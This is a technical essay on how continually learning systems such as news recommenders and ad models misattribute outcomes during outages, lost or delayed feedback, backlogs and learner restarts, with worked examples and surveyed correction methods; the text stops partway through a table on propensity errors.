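# Credit assignment across outages, restarts and sudden changes in continually learning systems

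## How a system in service learns, and what can break the loop

Most machine-learning models learn from a fixed body of data before they enter service, and their developers replace them when they become outdated. A continual learner keeps learning from the results of its own decisions while people use it. Its policy, the rule that maps a situation to an action or to probabilities of actions, changes as it learns. News and advertising recommenders work this way, as do some controllers and, since 2025, coding assistants whose makers retrain them on user traffic.

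Credit assignment means working out which decisions contributed to which results. It is harder for continual learners because they run for months or years and meet discontinuities. A discontinuity is a break in the system's operation or surroundings, such as a server outage or a sudden change in what users want. Unless engineers mark the break in the data, the learning software treats whatever followed as a consequence of the policy. A misattribution is an update that credits or blames the policy for an effect of a discontinuity.

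### A news recommender

One example is a website that has to choose which article to put at the top of its front page. *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt* (Agarwal, Bird and colleagues, 2016) describes a Microsoft system on the MSN homepage that waits ten minutes for a click and sends out a new model every five minutes. The example uses the same timings.

A reader opens the page at 9:00. The model receives the site's record of the reader (location, topics read before) and the list of available articles, and gives each article a probability. The software then draws one article at random according to those probabilities. The draw is random because a site that always shows the article it currently rates highest collects no evidence about the others.

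At the same moment, the software logs the situation, the chosen article, the probability with which the policy chose it (the propensity) and a unique key. If the reader clicks, the browser sends a message with the same key, and a separate service joins the click to the decision. This service holds every record for the full ten minutes, called the join window, even if the click comes immediately. Otherwise, articles that attract fast clicks would reach the learner before the rest and look better than they are. When the window closes, the service records a reward of 1 if a click has arrived, or a default reward of 0 if not.

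The completed record goes to the learner, which adjusts the model. Every five minutes the learner saves a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, and the web servers load it. A checkpoint that makes decisions is called a policy version.

The loop has a built-in lag. The 9:00 decision reaches the learner at 9:10 at the earliest, and by then two newer policy versions have gone live. Larger systems have longer lags. According to the *Sona Technical Report* (2026), Yandex Music's recommender waits at least 15 minutes to collect a listening session and delivers new weights every 10 minutes. The median delay between a listening event and the deployment of a model trained on it is 45 minutes, enough time for about four deployments.

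### Rewards, values and updates

Learning from rewards, as opposed to learning from correct answers, is reinforcement learning. Its simplest form is the bandit setting, in which each decision stands alone: the article this reader gets has no effect on the next reader. The aim is the highest average reward. Because the log contains propensities, engineers can estimate how a different policy would have done without running it. The inverse-propensity estimate of a policy π from N records is

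$$\hat{V}(\pi) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\{\pi(x_t)=a_t\}\,\frac{r_t}{p_t}$$

where x is the situation, a the logged action, r the reward and p the propensity. The indicator is 1 when π would have made the same choice and 0 otherwise. Suppose the site has ten candidate articles and, like MSN, picks one uniformly at random on 33% of page views and shows the favorite on the rest. A non-favorite then has a propensity of 0.033, so one click on it counts as about 30, while a click on the favorite counts as about 1.4. The weighting makes up for how rarely the site shows the other articles. It also means that one wrongly recorded click on a rare article does some twenty times the damage.

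To improve the policy itself, many systems use a policy-gradient update. Write θ for the model's adjustable numbers and α for a small step size:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,\big(r - b(x)\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid x)$$

The gradient term points in the direction that makes the chosen action more likely. The baseline b(x) is the reward expected in that situation. A reward above the baseline makes the action more likely, and a reward below it makes the action less likely. The choice of reward values therefore determines what the system learns to do. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, gives an example from a tool that suggests code. The reward is 0.75 for a suggestion the user accepts, −0.25 for one the user rejects and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is q, the average reward for showing a suggestion is q − 0.25,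 so the best policy is to show one only when q exceeds 25%.

Subtracting a baseline reduces noise in the update without changing its average direction. The probabilities of all actions sum to one, so the gradient term averages to zero over the policy's own choices, and it still averages to zero when multiplied by a number that is the same for every action. This holds when the actions come from the policy being updated, which is only approximately true here because of the lag in the loop.

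In the sequential setting an action also changes the situations that follow. A ride-hailing dispatcher who sends a driver across town has one driver fewer downtown for the next request. Here the learner has to maximize the return, the sum of future rewards with later ones counting for less:

$$G_t = \sum_{j=1}^{\infty} \gamma^{\,j-1}\, r_{t+j}$$

Here r_{t+j} is the reward j steps ahead. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how far ahead the learner effectively plans. *Learning while Deploying* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses γ = 0.9999 to train robots that act 30 times a second on chores lasting three to five minutes, with a reward only at the end. A success 9,000 steps (five minutes) away then keeps about 41% of its weight, whereas with γ = 0.99 it would keep practically none.

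The value V(s) of a state is the return to expect from there on. A learner could wait for the whole return before updating, but most bootstrap: they use the estimated value of the next state in place of rewards not yet seen. The one-step value target is

$$y_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma V(s_{t+1})$$

and the learner moves V(s_t) toward it. Errors travel backwards through this formula, since a wrong value for one state becomes part of the target for the state before it. And if the record breaks off between the two states, somebody has to decide what to put in the second term.

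### Five discontinuities

Serving downtime interrupts the loop at the decision step. If the news site's servers fail at 9:04 and come back at 9:30, the recommender makes no decisions in between, so the gap leaves no records. The outage does damage the records of decisions made in the minutes before it. A reader who loads the front page at 9:01 and tries to open the top article at 9:05 gets an error page. The join window then runs out, and the record goes to the learner with a reward of 0.

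When feedback is lost, the site keeps working and readers still click on articles, but the messages that report the clicks disappear before the join. Suppose 1,000 readers a minute open the page and 5% of them click. During a 20-minute fault, the learner receives 20,000 examples in a row labeled as failures. Of these, 1,000 are fake negatives, examples labeled as failures only because their positive outcome was late or lost.

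A learner restart or rollback disrupts the learning and deployment steps. The training process crashes and resumes from an old checkpoint, or engineers replace a bad model with an earlier version. Records of the replaced version's decisions keep arriving, and the learner may process some of them twice or attribute them to the wrong version.

A backlog builds up between the log and the learner when part of the pipeline stalls or traffic exceeds its capacity. The learner can then draw wrong conclusions from correct records, because event time (when something happened) and processing time (when the pipeline handled it) may be hours apart. For example, if clicks on the morning's headlines all arrive in the afternoon, a learner that uses processing time treats them as evidence about afternoon readers.

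The last kind, an environment jump, is a sudden change in users, inputs or rewards caused by something outside the system. Agarwal and colleagues saw breaking news suddenly change what MSN's readers were interested in. If a new policy version goes live at 9:00 and news of an earthquake breaks at 9:02, the version's click rate may rise for reasons unrelated to its choices.

Real changes in the world and faults inside the system are hard to tell apart from the data alone. For example, a drop in click rate at 9:20 could come from a dull news day or a broken click counter. Chip Huyen's lecture notes, *Data Distribution Shifts and Monitoring* (2022), attribute a large share of the apparent shifts on monitoring dashboards to internal errors, such as pipeline bugs, wrongly filled missing values and the wrong model version in service.

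### Did the outcome depend on the action?

Every misattribution is a mistake about whether the outcome depended on the action or would have happened anyway. A single record cannot show which is true, because the log holds only what happened after the reader got one particular article. Choosing articles at random makes it possible to tell on average, provided that everything else that affects clicks affects all articles equally.

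That condition can still hold during an outage. If a fault erases every click for 20 minutes, every reward is 0 and the term r − b(x) is the same for every article a given reader might have seen. By the averaging argument above, the policy-gradient updates then add noise but don't favor or disfavor any article on average. If the fault loses half the clicks at random, the average update still points in the right direction but is half as large.

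Lost feedback biases the policy when the loss is uneven. Suppose a separate service reports clicks on video, and only that service fails. The updates then drive the policy away from video, although readers like it as much as before. Some learners are vulnerable even when the loss is uniform. One that estimates each article's click rate and shows the highest will record zeros for the articles it showed during the outage and keep the old estimates for the rest, so the ranking can reverse even though readers' tastes haven't changed. In the sequential setting, a stop also cuts off future rewards, so actions with delayed rewards lose more than actions with immediate ones.

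Sometimes the policy itself causes the stop. A robot that swings its arm into a shelf and trips the emergency switch should learn from that, but if an engineer deletes every record near a stop, the data it needs to do so is lost.

### What breaks in practice

The most useful public evidence on what causes outages comes from Google. *How ML Breaks* (Papasian and Underwood, 2020) draws on almost 15 years of running large machine-learning pipelines to examine outages in one of the company's largest and oldest continuous pipelines. It classifies the outages by whether machine learning caused them and by whether they came from distributing work across many machines. Most had little to do with machine learning and more to do with the pipeline being distributed.

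That review's abstract gives no percentages, but *Demystifying ML in Production*, a later talk by the Google engineer McGlohon, classes 30% of the causes as inherent to machine learning and 40% as inherent to distributed systems. The review classified failures in two separate ways, so these categories may overlap. Huyen's *Data Distribution Shifts and Monitoring* counts 96 failures, 60 of them with causes not directly related to machine learning. The remaining 37.5% is somewhat above McGlohon's 30%, perhaps only because the two accounts classified causes differently. Huyen's examples of non-ML causes include scheduler mistakes and errors in joining data from several sources, which is the step where the news recommender attaches clicks to decisions.

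Underwood (2021) observes in *SRE for ML* that once a model is stable, its quality problems often come from stalled pipelines, resource shortages or serving configuration. Underwood considers these matters for reliability engineers rather than the people who built the model, but calls the division of labor between them an unsolved question.

The Google figures count causes of outages at one company. They show that opportunities for misattribution are common, but not how often misattribution happens, because they do not measure what any model learned from the data an outage left behind.

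### The case for learning in service

Those opportunities are multiplying because more kinds of systems now learn this way. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports that Cursor, a maker of coding tools, ships a retrained version of its Composer model as often as every five hours. Wang and colleagues had 16 two-armed robots restock groceries and brew tea while sending their experience to one central learner, which returned an updated policy every 50 training steps. Average scores across eight tasks reached 95%. *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (2026) found that online practice can also improve performance on tasks that were not practised. Neither result covers long service, as each online run in the 16-robot experiment lasted four hours.

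Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, generalize the trend into an argument against what they call the train-then-fix paradigm, in which engineers freeze a policy at deployment and retrain it once it has decayed. Their claim concerns "measurable deployment", where the world is too complex for the system to find an optimal policy with its resources, but a reward signal remains available. The world keeps changing through the system's own actions, outside forces such as seasons and wear, revised goals, and situations that training never covered. They conclude that the best systems never stop learning, because no policy the system can reach stays best.

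Behdin and colleagues' strongest evidence from a system in service is Lyft, which in 2021 began matching drivers to riders with a method that updates itself from live results. Lyft's engineers first tested the method by alternating it with the old one in live traffic. The company credited it with millions of extra rides and more than $30 million in added revenue a year. Behdin and colleagues also report a toy experiment with a simulated pendulum whose joint slowly rusts, where a frozen policy fails but a continual learner keeps up.

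They concede the objection that periodic retraining is already a form of adaptation, but they would rather the system decided when to retrain, a choice people usually make. To the objection that a frozen policy is safer because engineers can test it exhaustively, they answer that such a policy performs worse as the world changes. That answer works for slow drift, like the rusting pendulum's, but is weaker for a 20-minute loss of clicks, during which the frozen policy would have continued unchanged and the continual learner would have trained on the zeros.

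None of Behdin and colleagues' four kinds of change is a fault in the learner's own data pipeline. They acknowledge that a degrading sensor can corrupt the learning signal, and they limit their position to cases where the reward signal "exists and can be trusted". They count click-through rates and suggestion acceptance among the reliable signals. That is fair in normal operation, but during an outage a click-through rate is wrong, and the error can't be detected from the number alone. They also advise engineers to treat checkpoints as evolving rather than as versioned artifacts. But after a crash, an engineer who has to reconstruct which policy made which decision will want version labels.

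## Late and lost feedback: when an outage looks like a failure

The news site records a failure when the join window closes without a click, because readers who ignore an article send no signal. A reader whose click was lost therefore leaves the same record as an uninterested reader.

### Two paths to one record

In the system that Agarwal and colleagues built, MSN's front-end servers send the record of a decision, and the reader's browser reports the click directly. The join service matches the two by their key and starts its timer when that key first arrives.

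The path that carries decision records can fail while the path that carries clicks keeps working, or the reverse. A lost decision record leaves its click with nothing to match, so the learner has one fewer example. If a click is lost instead, the learner gets an example that looks complete but has the wrong label.

Suppose the click path fails from 9:00 to 9:20, and most readers who click do so within a minute. The join service still releases each record ten minutes after the decision. The record of a decision made at 8:52 is released at 9:02, and its click, if there was one, probably arrived before the fault. From about 9:10 until about 9:30, ten minutes after engineers have repaired the fault, nearly every record the learner receives has a reward of 0.

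That lag gives the engineers some time. With 1,000 page views a minute and a click rate of 5%, about 50 clicks arrive each minute, and a minute with none almost never happens by chance. An alarm on the click count could stop the release of records by 9:02, before most of the false zeros reach the learner. Partial losses are harder to catch, because a fault that destroys a fifth of the clicks lowers the count from 50 to 40, and the count falls that low by chance about once every twelve minutes.

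### How an equal loss reverses a ranking

Suppose article A has a true click rate of 10% and the site has shown it only for the last 6 hours. Article B has a true click rate of 8% and has been on the site for 24 hours. The site shows both at a steady rate. Then, at some point in the last 6 hours, all clicks go missing for two hours. A learner that divides clicks by displays arrives at these estimates:

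$$\hat{p}_A = 10\% \times \tfrac{4}{6} = 6.67\%, \qquad \hat{p}_B = 8\% \times \tfrac{22}{24} = 7.33\%$$

B now ranks above A because both articles lost every click for the same two hours, which are a third of A's history but only a twelfth of B's. In this example, any loss longer than 90 minutes reverses the order.

The reversal would not have happened if the site had shown both articles for the same 6 hours, because the loss would have lowered both rates by the same proportion, to 6.67% and 5.33%. Engineers who suspect a fault can therefore limit comparisons to the hours when both articles were on the page. New articles are the most vulnerable because they have the shortest histories.

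How long the mistake lasts depends on exploration. If the site keeps showing both articles at the old rates, A regains the lead after about 1.6 hours. If it always shows the current leader, it stops showing A, whose estimate stays at 6.67% indefinitely while B's climbs back toward 8%. If exploration gives A a twentieth of its former traffic, A takes more than two days to recover, longer than most news stories last.

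### Clicks that arrive in a burst

Sometimes clicks are delayed rather than lost. Suppose click messages pile up in a queue from 12:00 to 14:00. At 50 clicks a minute, 6,000 are waiting when the queue starts moving again. The site led with a sports story until 14:00 and with a politics story afterwards, and both have a true click rate of 5%.

A learner that works by processing time divides the clicks it receives in a period by the displays in that period, so it gives the sports story a click rate of zero and credits the delayed clicks to the politics story. If the queue empties within five minutes, the politics story appears to get 6,250 clicks from 5,000 displays, a rate of 125%, which even a crude check will catch. If the queue takes two hours to empty, the apparent rate is 10%, which is twice the true rate but believable. The slower recovery is therefore more likely to mislead the learner.

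Keys prevent this error because each click carries the key of the decision that produced it. But the join service can still wrongly treat clicks as late. If it measures the window in processing time, all but the last few minutes' worth of the 6,000 clicks arrive too late, and the zeros recorded for the sports story remain. If it uses event time, meaning the time when the reader clicked, the clicks count as long as the service still has the matching decisions open.

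The service therefore needs a way to determine when it can safely close a window. Many stream-processing systems use a watermark, an estimate of the event time up to which all messages have arrived. In normal operation the watermark runs slightly behind the clock. When the click queue stalls, the watermark should stall too, so decisions made after that point stay open until their clicks arrive. This only helps with late clicks; if the messages have been destroyed, somebody has to declare the period incomplete.

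### Uneven delays and the uniform wait

Delays can mislead a learner even when every click arrives, if clicks on some articles arrive sooner than clicks on others. Agarwal and colleagues simulated this on a day of MSN's production logs. They assigned a random 80% of the data to training and the rest to testing, and kept the records in time order. In the training data, they moved the clicks on the two most popular articles ahead of all other clicks, as if the join service had released them immediately. They then compared the policy's estimated performance on the training and test data.

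On unaltered data, the two estimates agreed within 5%. With the early clicks, the training estimate was 1.3 times the test estimate. The ratio rose to 1.7 with a constant learning rate, which gives recent records more influence. Their explanation is that the learner learned from the popular articles' clicks first, then forgot those articles' importance as other data came in.

The ratios measure how far the system overestimated its own policy, not how many clicks a live site would lose. The distinction matters because engineers use such estimates to decide whether a new policy is good enough to deploy.

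The Microsoft system handles late clicks by waiting the same ten minutes in every case, which works as long as nearly all clicks arrive within that time. When the feed stalls for two hours, the wait ends before the clicks arrive, so the system records only zeros.

A longer window would cover more stalls but would slow down learning. Ktena, Myana and colleagues (2019), in *Addressing Delayed Feedback for Continuous Training with Neural Networks in CTR prediction*, report that at Twitter even a five-minute delay to model updates could badly hurt performance. *Model-Agnostic Online Certificate-Driven Calibration for Time Series Forecasting Under Distribution Shift* (2026) found that forecasting accuracy also worsened as the delay before the true values arrived grew from one step to twice the forecast horizon. The forecasting system could still detect changes in conditions from current inputs,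 and a recommender could do the same while its clicks are missing.

A learner can also learn from early signs of the final result. *Impatient Bandits* (2025) derives how much this can help. The learner loses nothing to the delay if the early signs predict the final reward perfectly, but does no better than by waiting if they are uninformative. In an outage, early signs are most useful when they reach the learner by a different route from the final reward.

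### Learning first and correcting later

Advertisers face the same problem with much longer delays, because conversions, such as purchases, can come days after the click. A system that waited for every conversion would always be learning from clicks made weeks earlier. So since at least 2014, researchers have developed ways to train on incomplete records and correct for the missing conversions.

In 2019, Twitter's system sent every displayed ad to the learner immediately, labeled as a failure, without waiting to see whether the user clicked. If the user later clicked, it sent the same example again, labeled as a success. With a true click rate of 10%, 1,000 displays produce 1,000 failures and 100 successes, so the apparent rate is 100/1,100, or 9.1%. The gap between the true and apparent rates grows with the click rate.

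Ktena and colleagues corrected for the duplicates with importance weights, which make some examples count for more than others. Write f for the model's predicted click probability and y for the label, 1 for a click and 0 otherwise. Their loss, the quantity that training minimizes, is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_i \Big( y_i\,[1+f_i]\,\log f_i \;+\; (1-y_i)\,[(1-f_i)(1+f_i)]\,\log(1-f_i) \Big)$$

The software treats the terms in square brackets as fixed numbers during each update. At f = 0.1, each success has a weight of 1.1 and each failure a weight of 0.99. The 100 successes then count as 110 and the 1,000 failures as 990, which gives a success rate of 110 out of 1,100, the correct 10%. Ktena and colleagues prove that the prediction settles at the true rate, provided every click eventually arrives.

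They tested the loss for a week on live Twitter traffic, with 1% of it assigned to each method. Revenue per thousand ad requests was 55% higher than with ordinary training on the same stream of premature failures. The test did not account for advertisers' budgets, so the figure may overstate the commercial gain, but it shows how much uncorrected fake negatives can reduce revenue. Another correction, which had done about as well on logged data, became unstable after two days of live use.

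Two years later, Gu, Sheng and colleagues (2021), in *Real Negatives Matter*, described a system for Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, that waits a short time (15 minutes in their experiments on logged data) before sending an example to the learner. When the final outcome is known, the system sends the example again with the correct label, whether success or failure. This avoids a problem with Twitter's method, which overrepresents people who convert in the training data because it repeats only the successes.

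Gu and colleagues replayed public logs from the advertising company Criteo, in which only 35% of conversions arrive within 15 minutes. They measured AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. A model that had stopped learning before the test period scored 0.8075. One that kept learning, waiting 15 minutes for each outcome but never correcting the fake negatives, did worse, at 0.7989. Adding the repeated examples and importance weights raised the score to 0.8394, close to the 0.8429 of a model given every outcome in advance.

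On logs from Alibaba's shopping site Taobao, by contrast, 55% of conversions arrive within 15 minutes, and uncorrected learning beat the frozen model on AUC. Whether to keep learning or pause therefore depends on how much feedback is missing, and in a total loss of clicks, all of it is. In live tests at Alibaba, the corrected method raised the conversion rate by 8.5% over the frozen model.

### Two clocks in 2026

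The newest systems model the delays explicitly. Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *TWICE*, describe a system for ads in Kwai, an app owned by the Chinese video company Kuaishou. It has to predict whether a user who clicks on an ad will convert within 30 days, but it releases each click to the learner after only an hour or so. The two quantities are related by

$$p_{\text{1 hour}}(x) = p_{\text{30 days}}(x)\; F(\text{1 hour} \mid x)$$

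where F is the share of eventual conversions that arrive within the first hour. If 2% of clicks convert within an hour and F is 40%, the 30-day rate is 5%. The one-hour data alone can't separate an ad that rarely sells from one that sells slowly, so the system has to learn F from conversions as they arrive.

Learning the delays is difficult because arriving conversions give a distorted picture of them. If an advertising campaign started yesterday, every conversion that arrives today has a delay of less than two days, because the campaign has no older clicks. TWICE corrects for this by keeping the time of every earlier click and the conversion probability the model gave it. For each arriving conversion, it calculates how many conversions to expect from clicks of each age, then learns the delays relative to that expectation.

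In an eight-day test on 10% of Kwai's advertising traffic, TWICE raised revenue by 1.9% and conversions by 2.1% over the company's existing model, which already corrected for delays. Kuaishou then deployed TWICE to all traffic. These gains are far smaller than Twitter's 55%, mostly because TWICE was compared with a much better baseline.

*Modeling Cascaded Delay Feedback for Online Net Conversion Rate Prediction* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds refunds, which can come weeks after a purchase. A late refund has the opposite effect from a late purchase, which makes a good recommendation look like a failure. Until the refund arrives, a bad recommendation looks like a success, so a learner whose refund feed broke down would overestimate how well its recommendations work. On logs from Taobao, the researchers' method outperformed earlier ones that they had adapted to the task.

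*MTL-MHOL* (Tejera Vicente, Hagen and colleagues, 2026) avoids premature labels by dividing the waiting period into consecutive time windows and training a separate output of the model for each. A click without a conversion counts as a failure for a window only after that window has elapsed. Until then, a mask excludes the click from that window's part of the loss. The model can thus learn about quick conversions from this morning's clicks before the later windows have elapsed. On logged data, the method matched an established delayed-feedback correction and beat several models without such a correction.

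### When the outage changes the delays

All these methods were developed for ordinary operation, where delays follow much the same pattern from day to day. Li and colleagues explicitly assume that the distribution of delays among similar clicks stays the same over the whole 30 days. The tests at Twitter, Alibaba and Kuaishou used normal traffic, so we have to work out from the methods' formulas how they would behave in an outage.

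Twitter's loss assumes the least about timing, with no delay model and no deadline, and it does best when clicks are late. While the click feed is down, the learner gets only failures and its predictions fall toward zero. When the clicks arrive, each produces a second, corrected example, and the predictions recover. Ktena and colleagues acknowledge as a weakness that the false failures always come before the corrections. A long outage extends the time the system spends making decisions with predictions that are too low. If a third of the clicks never arrive, the model settles at 6.67% when the true rate is 10%, and the loss cannot correct the error.

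Methods with an explicit delay model can go wrong in both cases. The 2014 method, by Olivier Chapelle, treats a recent click without a conversion as undecided. The probability of having observed nothing after a time e is

$$1 - f + f\,e^{-\lambda e}$$

where f is the probability of an eventual conversion and 1/λ is the average delay. (The e in the base of the exponential is the usual constant.) If the average delay is ten minutes, only 0.25% of conversions should still be outstanding after an hour. An hour into an outage, the model therefore treats an unanswered record as an almost certain failure, although the record contains no information.

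Alibaba's 2021 method and that of Luo and colleagues share a weakness, which is that both calculate their importance weights from an estimate of how often conversions arrive late. Luo and colleagues train that estimate beforehand on historical logs, so it would stay at its usual level even if every conversion were late.

TWICE would handle an outage that stops clicks, but not one that stalls the conversion feed. If the servers stop and nobody can click on ads for two hours, the system records few clicks for that period and so predicts few conversions from them. If the conversion feed stalls, the delays between clicks and conversions appear to change. Each click goes to the conversion model only once, so clicks that are released during the stall and wrongly labelled as failures are never corrected. When the late conversions arrive, the system overestimates how long conversions take if it stamps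 them with their arrival time. Suppose its estimate of the share arriving within an hour falls from 40% to 30%. The usual one-hour rate of 2% then implies a 30-day rate of 6.7% instead of 5%, and the system overvalues ads until the estimate recovers.

The mask used by Tejera Vicente and colleagues is probably the easiest to adapt. It compares the end of each window with a cutoff time, which they set to the end of the training data. With that cutoff, the mask would count a window as complete even if the conversion feed had been down throughout. If engineers instead set the cutoff to the last moment for which the feed is known to be complete, the same formula would hold back the doubtful failures. They would also have to hold back the successes from that period, or the learner would train only on its successes. TWICE already uses an event-time watermark to decide when to delete old clicks,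 so a production system can track such a cutoff.

Theory offers some guarantees without a stable delay distribution. They concern regret, the reward a learner loses compared with the best fixed policy in hindsight. Levy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Adversarial Contextual Bandits with General Function Approximation*, lets an adversary choose every delay. With K actions, T decisions and a finite list Π of candidate policies, the regret is at most of the order

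$$\sqrt{KT\log|\Pi|} + \sqrt{D\log|\Pi|}$$

where D is the sum of all delays, counted in decisions. Suppose an outage covers n decisions and all their clicks arrive when it ends. The delays add up to about n²/2, so the second term grows in proportion to n. In other words, an outage twice as long costs at most about twice as much.

That guarantee is reassuring in principle but of little use for a real site. A two-hour outage at 1,000 decisions a minute covers 120,000 decisions, and the square root of D is about 85,000. The news site collects only 72,000 clicks in a whole day, so the learner could lose all of them and still be within the guarantee. The guarantee also covers only feedback that eventually arrives.

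### When only totals arrive

So far each click has carried a key, but some systems receive only totals, such as a day's sales after a campaign on radio, television and the web. In *Bandits with Delayed, Aggregated Anonymous Feedback*, Pike-Burke, Agrawal and colleagues (2017) studied how much a learner can learn from such totals. In each round the learner chooses an action, whose reward arrives after a random delay. At the end of the round, the learner observes only the sum of the rewards that arrived during it, without knowing which actions earned them.

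The solution is to repeat each action many times in a row. During a long run of action A, most arriving rewards come from A. Errors arise only because some of the previous action's rewards arrive after the run starts and some of A's arrive after it ends. Pike-Burke and colleagues show that the expected error in a run's total is no larger than the average delay, if each reward is at most 1. With an average delay of 50 rounds and a run of 5,000, the expected error in the estimate of A's average reward is at most 0.01.

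Their algorithm works in phases. It plays each remaining action in a long run, drops actions that score clearly below the best, and then repeats the process with longer runs and a stricter tolerance. In some versions it also discards the observations from a bridge period between phases, so that leftovers from one phase don't influence the next. The regret is at most of the order

$$\sqrt{KT\log K} + K\,\mathbb{E}[\tau]$$

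where E[τ] is the average delay, provided that the learner knows the average and a reasonable upper limit on the delays. This is about the same as when every reward comes labeled with its action. In simulations with two actions that paid off 50% and 60% of the time, the regret was also of the same order as with labeled rewards, though larger by a constant factor.

The proof requires the delays to be independent, but an outage delays thousands of rewards together. Suppose action A succeeds 60% of the time and B 50%, and the algorithm plays A for 5,000 rounds and then B for 5,000. An outage holds back the rewards from A's last 2,000 rounds and releases them during B's run. The algorithm credits those 1,200 successes to B, so A appears to succeed 36% of the time and B 74%. Once the tolerance is below that gap, the algorithm drops A and never plays it again.

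In *Nonstochastic Bandits with Composite Anonymous Feedback*, Cesa-Bianchi, Cesari and colleagues (2021) allow an action's effect to be spread in any way over the following d rounds. Their method repeats each action for at least 2d + 1 rounds and learns only from the last d + 1, by which time the effects of earlier actions have ended. With K actions and T rounds, the regret is of the order of √((d+1)KT), and they prove that no algorithm can do much better.

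The learner has to know the limit on the delay, d, in advance, however, and d would have to cover the longest outage. If rounds last a minute and d rises from 10 to 120 to allow for two-hour stalls, the bound on regret rises by a factor of 3.3, and this higher bound applies on ordinary days too. For learners that don't know d, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues cite a weaker guarantee, in which regret grows with T to the power 2/3 instead of 1/2. *Biased Dueling Bandits with Stochastic Delayed Feedback* (2024) extends the summed-reward setting to learners that compare two actions at a time, again with a known limit on the delay.

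Coding agents raise a similar problem, because a task may take dozens of turns and produce a single score at the end. *Optimistic Online Learning for Coding Agents with Aggregate Feedback* (2026) analyzes a learner that chooses how to steer the agent at each turn but observes only the total reward for the task. The learner predicts the reward of each turn and uses the difference between the predicted and actual totals as a correction. The predictions cancel out on average, so they don't bias the learner even when they are wrong. Accurate predictions also lower the bound on its regret. Regret here compares the learner with the best single steering policy, so the bound can't be used to tell which turn made a task succeed.

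Waiting longer doesn't always help either. *Regret without Optimal-Arm Feedback under Reward-Dependent Delays* (2026) constructs cases in which feedback arrives later for better actions and never arrives for the best one. Halving an action's distance from the best possible reward doubles its delay. A learner that trusts the feedback it has so far will favor the worse actions. Something similar could happen on a news site if the best articles keep people reading the longest and the reward arrives only when they finish.

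### Clearing the backlog

Repairing a feed still leaves a backlog of data to handle. For pipeline backlogs, McGlohon recommends enabling pushback, prioritizing workloads and provisioning for recovery.

With pushback, an overloaded stage makes earlier stages slow down or hold their data so that none is lost. In a feedback pipeline, the join service must also hold its windows open. If it keeps closing them on schedule while the click queue slows down, pushback itself produces fake negatives. Holding the windows open takes storage. At 1,000 decisions a minute, a ten-minute window keeps 10,000 records open, and a two-hour stall adds 120,000. The message queues that Agarwal and colleagues used can replay up to seven days of data, so a stall of a few hours need not cause any data loss. Each record should also include its policy version, since 24 newer versions may go live during a two-hour stall.

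A recovering system that prioritizes data should process click messages before it releases joined records, because a missing click does more harm than a late example. Releasing the newest records first would then help the learner catch up with current readers, while releasing the oldest first would preserve the sequence of events. Levy's result for learners that predict rewards with a general model assumes that feedback arrives in the order of the decisions, so it wouldn't cover newest-first recovery. Releasing all the records for one category of article before the others would recreate the uneven delays of the MSN test.

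How long this lasts depends on the pipeline's spare capacity. A pipeline that can process 1.25 times its normal traffic needs eight hours to clear a two-hour backlog, because each hour it can process only 15 minutes' worth of old data alongside the new. At twice the normal traffic, it needs two hours. The learner in Agarwal and colleagues' system handled 2,000 events a second on MSN data, twice the capacity needed for a site with 1,000 events a second. Kuaishou's hourly update takes 29 minutes, so it also has about twice the capacity it needs. A pipeline with no spare capacity never catches up, so its clicks keep arriving two hours late, and a ten-minute join window measured in processing time will record every one of them as a zero.

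## Restarts, rollbacks and replayed data: recording which policy acted

When the learner restarts, it loads a saved copy of the model, replays stored events to catch up, and resumes learning. The servers that make decisions usually keep running while the learner is down, so the policy it restores may not be the one that chose the actions in those events.

### A crash and its replay

Suppose the news site's learner saves version 42 of the policy at 9:30 and version 43 at 9:35, and the web servers load each version as it is saved. The learner crashes at 9:38. Its stored copy of version 43 is damaged, so at 9:45 it restarts from version 42 and replays the records it has received since 9:30, while the web servers are still using version 43. The Decision Service, the general-purpose system that Agarwal and colleagues built and MSN uses, also recovers by loading its last saved model and replaying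 the message queue from that point.

The learner can resume at the right point only if the checkpoint includes its position in the queue. Starting too late skips records, and starting too early counts some twice. Double counting can distort click rates because a replay repeats only one stretch of time, which then gets double weight. Suppose an article got clicks on 4% of its first 1,000 displays and 8% of the next 1,000. Its average is 6%, but a learner that counts the later displays twice would calculate 6.7%.

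The order of events affects any learner that gives recent records more influence. Suppose a learner starts with an estimated click rate of 5% and moves it a tenth of the way toward each new outcome. After one click and nine non-clicks, the estimate is 5.6% if the click came first and 11.7% if it came last. Real systems take much smaller steps, but a replay that works through one server's records before another's can push an estimate in the same direction thousands of times in a row.

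A checkpoint that holds only the model's weights loses the state of the optimizer, which turns gradients into updates. Adam, a common optimizer, scales each step using running averages of past gradients. When the gradients are mostly noise, these averages keep a typical step to about a quarter of the learning rate. After a restart without them, the first step is the full learning rate, and steps take about twenty updates to return to their usual size. One restart does little harm, but a learner that restarts every hour keeps adding noise to its policy. *AutoRL* (2026) describes a system of AI agents that manages training runs and restores the optimizer along with the model, the step counter and, where available, the random-number state and the position in the data.

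Some policies also have a recurrent memory, a summary of earlier inputs that they carry from one decision to the next. If a web server restarts in the middle of a reader's visit, the policy makes its next choice with a blank memory. A learner that later reconstructs the visit from the log without accounting for the restart restores the memory and calculates a different probability for that choice than the server used.

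### Old propensities on new decisions

The most damaging error occurs when the log has no propensities and the learner recalculates them from whichever model it has loaded. In the example, it would apply version 42's probabilities to choices that version 43 made.

Suppose version 42's favorite is article A and version 43's is article B. As before, the site has ten articles and shows the favorite with probability 0.703 and each of the others with probability 0.033. A's true click rate is 6% and B's is 5%. The inverse-propensity formula gives these estimates from 10,000 of version 43's decisions:

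| Article | Times shown | Clicks | Estimate with version 43's propensities | Estimate with version 42's propensities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 330 | 20 | 20 / (0.033 × 10,000) = 6.1% | 20 / (0.703 × 10,000) = 0.3% |
| B | 7,030 | 352 | 352 / (0.703 × 10,000) = 5.0% | 352 / (0.033 × 10,000) = 106.7% |

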